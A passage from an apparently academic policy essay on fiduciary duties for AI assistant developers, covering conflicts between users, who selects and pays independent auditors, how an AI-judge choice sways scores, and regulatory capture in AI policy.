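- They would have to look for harm that builds up over weeks of conversation, which a user may not notice. This has a cost in privacy, because the developer must watch its users more closely.
- They would have to announce important changes to an assistant in advance and give reasons.
- They could not remake an assistant that people already rely on just to fit the company's own idea of what is good for them, even if the change lost the company money.

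These duties depend on how much an assistant invites people to rely on it. A companion that someone talks to every day clearly invites reliance, and so does a general assistant that has stored months of personal details. A single-session tool invites much less, so a passenger who asks a booking site's assistant for one flight to Mumbai might get little protection. If the duties did apply there, the operator would share them, because Lange assigns them to whoever controls the relevant decisions.

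Companies may reply that they can't owe such duties to so many people. Erickson answers that law firms and medical practices could have made the same complaint. The comparison is not very reassuring, since law firms serve far fewer people. The legal scholars Khan and Pozen had raised similar doubts about an earlier proposal to treat online platforms as fiduciaries. They argued that the platforms' conflict of interest is structural, that the duty would be hard to enforce at such a scale, and that it might displace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting the proposal to assistants that people rely on over time and by presenting it as an addition to regulation.

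### When users want different things

A lawyer can't represent both sides in a lawsuit, but an AI developer may serve both a tenant and her landlord. Users also disagree about how a shared model should behave, so almost any change will disappoint some of them. It is hard to see how a developer could be loyal to all of them at once. Lange discusses what a developer owes each user but leaves conflicts between users for later work.

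Trust law offers a partial answer. A trustee often has beneficiaries with opposing interests, such as a widow who lives on the income from a fund and children who will inherit whatever is left. The trustee still owes loyalty to all of them, and the law requires him to be impartial, which means weighing their interests fairly and keeping his own out of the decision. By analogy, a duty of loyalty can't settle whether an assistant's answers should be terse or long, but it can forbid the developer to base that choice on which makes more money.

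The developer must still decide what counts as fair, which again means choosing between averages, medians and floors. It can avoid some conflicts by letting users choose their own settings, as Lange recommends for changes based on the company's view of users' welfare. However, some users would probably choose the flattering version.

An assistant can serve direct opponents, such as the tenant and the landlord, in separate conversations, provided that it keeps their information separate and its developer doesn't care who wins. The developer does have a stake if the landlord is a large property company with a valuable contract. To stay impartial, the developer must then act against its own financial interest, and users would have trouble telling whether it had.

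### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the checker

Users can't check whether a developer keeps these promises, so someone else has to. A checker would usually need the developer's cooperation to precisely measure commercial influence as Qiu and Mei define it. The checker's independence depends on how the developer can reward or punish it.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who can end the work |
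|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hires an auditor | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| An evaluator works inside the company by agreement | The developer, or both sides | Either side | The developer, by withdrawing access |
| Researchers test the public product | The researchers | Their employer or a funder | The funder, or the developer by closing their accounts |
| A public body assigns an auditor from a pool | The public body | All developers, through a fee | The public body |

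An evaluator inside an AI company may see training data and internal tests that outsiders can't, but if the company grants this access voluntarily, the evaluator has reason to avoid annoying it. Boeing's certification staff had a similar but worse problem, because Boeing also paid them. Researchers who test the public product are freer to publish bad news, but they see only the assistant's answers.

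A developer that hires its own auditors can also hire several and publish only the most favourable report. Suppose five auditors would each independently detect bias in an assistant 80 percent of the time. If a public body assigned one of them, that auditor would miss the bias 20 percent of the time. If the developer privately hired all five, it would have a 67 percent chance of getting at least one clean report.

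When AI models act as judges, a developer might be able to get a better score by switching judges, without hiring a second auditor. Rhodes and Singer used a Claude model as their main judge, then had models from two other companies score the same answers. Every judge ranked the tested models in the same order, but a single model's score could differ by as much as 0.22 depending on the judge, and the gap between the best and worst models was only about 0.33. A law that required a minimum score would therefore have to specify the judge, or developers could choose a lenient one. Rankings are safer to rely on, though they can't show whether even the best assistant is good enough.

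Lange proposes reviewers who have no commercial relationship with the developer, can see its training data, monitoring systems and cost estimates, and may publish what they find. The developer could hardly pay them directly, so a common pool with random assignment and repeat checks, like the one that worked for pollution audits in Gujarat, would fit the proposal well. Repeat checks should be easier for software than for factories, since a second auditor can ask the same version of a model the same questions. But developers would then have a strong reason to influence whoever ran the pool.

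### Who writes the rules for AI

Laws could make any of these protections compulsory, which gives developers a reason to influence the laws. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about regulatory capture. In 15 of the interviews, experts identified agenda-setting as a way the industry gains influence. They identified advocacy in 13, the capture of academic research in 10 and the management of information in 9. The experts worried mainly about weak rules, missing rules and rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others.

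The first two of these worries are about what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. The interviews are good evidence that the industry has ways to influence policy, but they record experts' opinions and can't show that any particular rule would have been different without the industry's influence. They also date from an earlier stage of the debate.

Developers have already written many of the rules for how an assistant should behave. In Rhodes and Singer's collection, 68 percent of the rules in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents were ones that an assistant could obey or break in a single response. The share was 32 percent for laws on AI transparency and 25 percent for financial conduct regulations. Laws usually address companies rather than assistants. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI.

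This comparison covers only 11 documents. A duty on a company can also be more useful than a rule for its product, because a court can fine the company. Writing rules for one's own product where no public rule exists is not capture, but it would be closer to capture if developers then used those rules to persuade legislators that a law was unnecessary. Lange sees a similar danger in the fiduciary proposal, because developers could claim to follow it without removing the conflict of interest, and others might wrongly treat it as a reason not to regulate.
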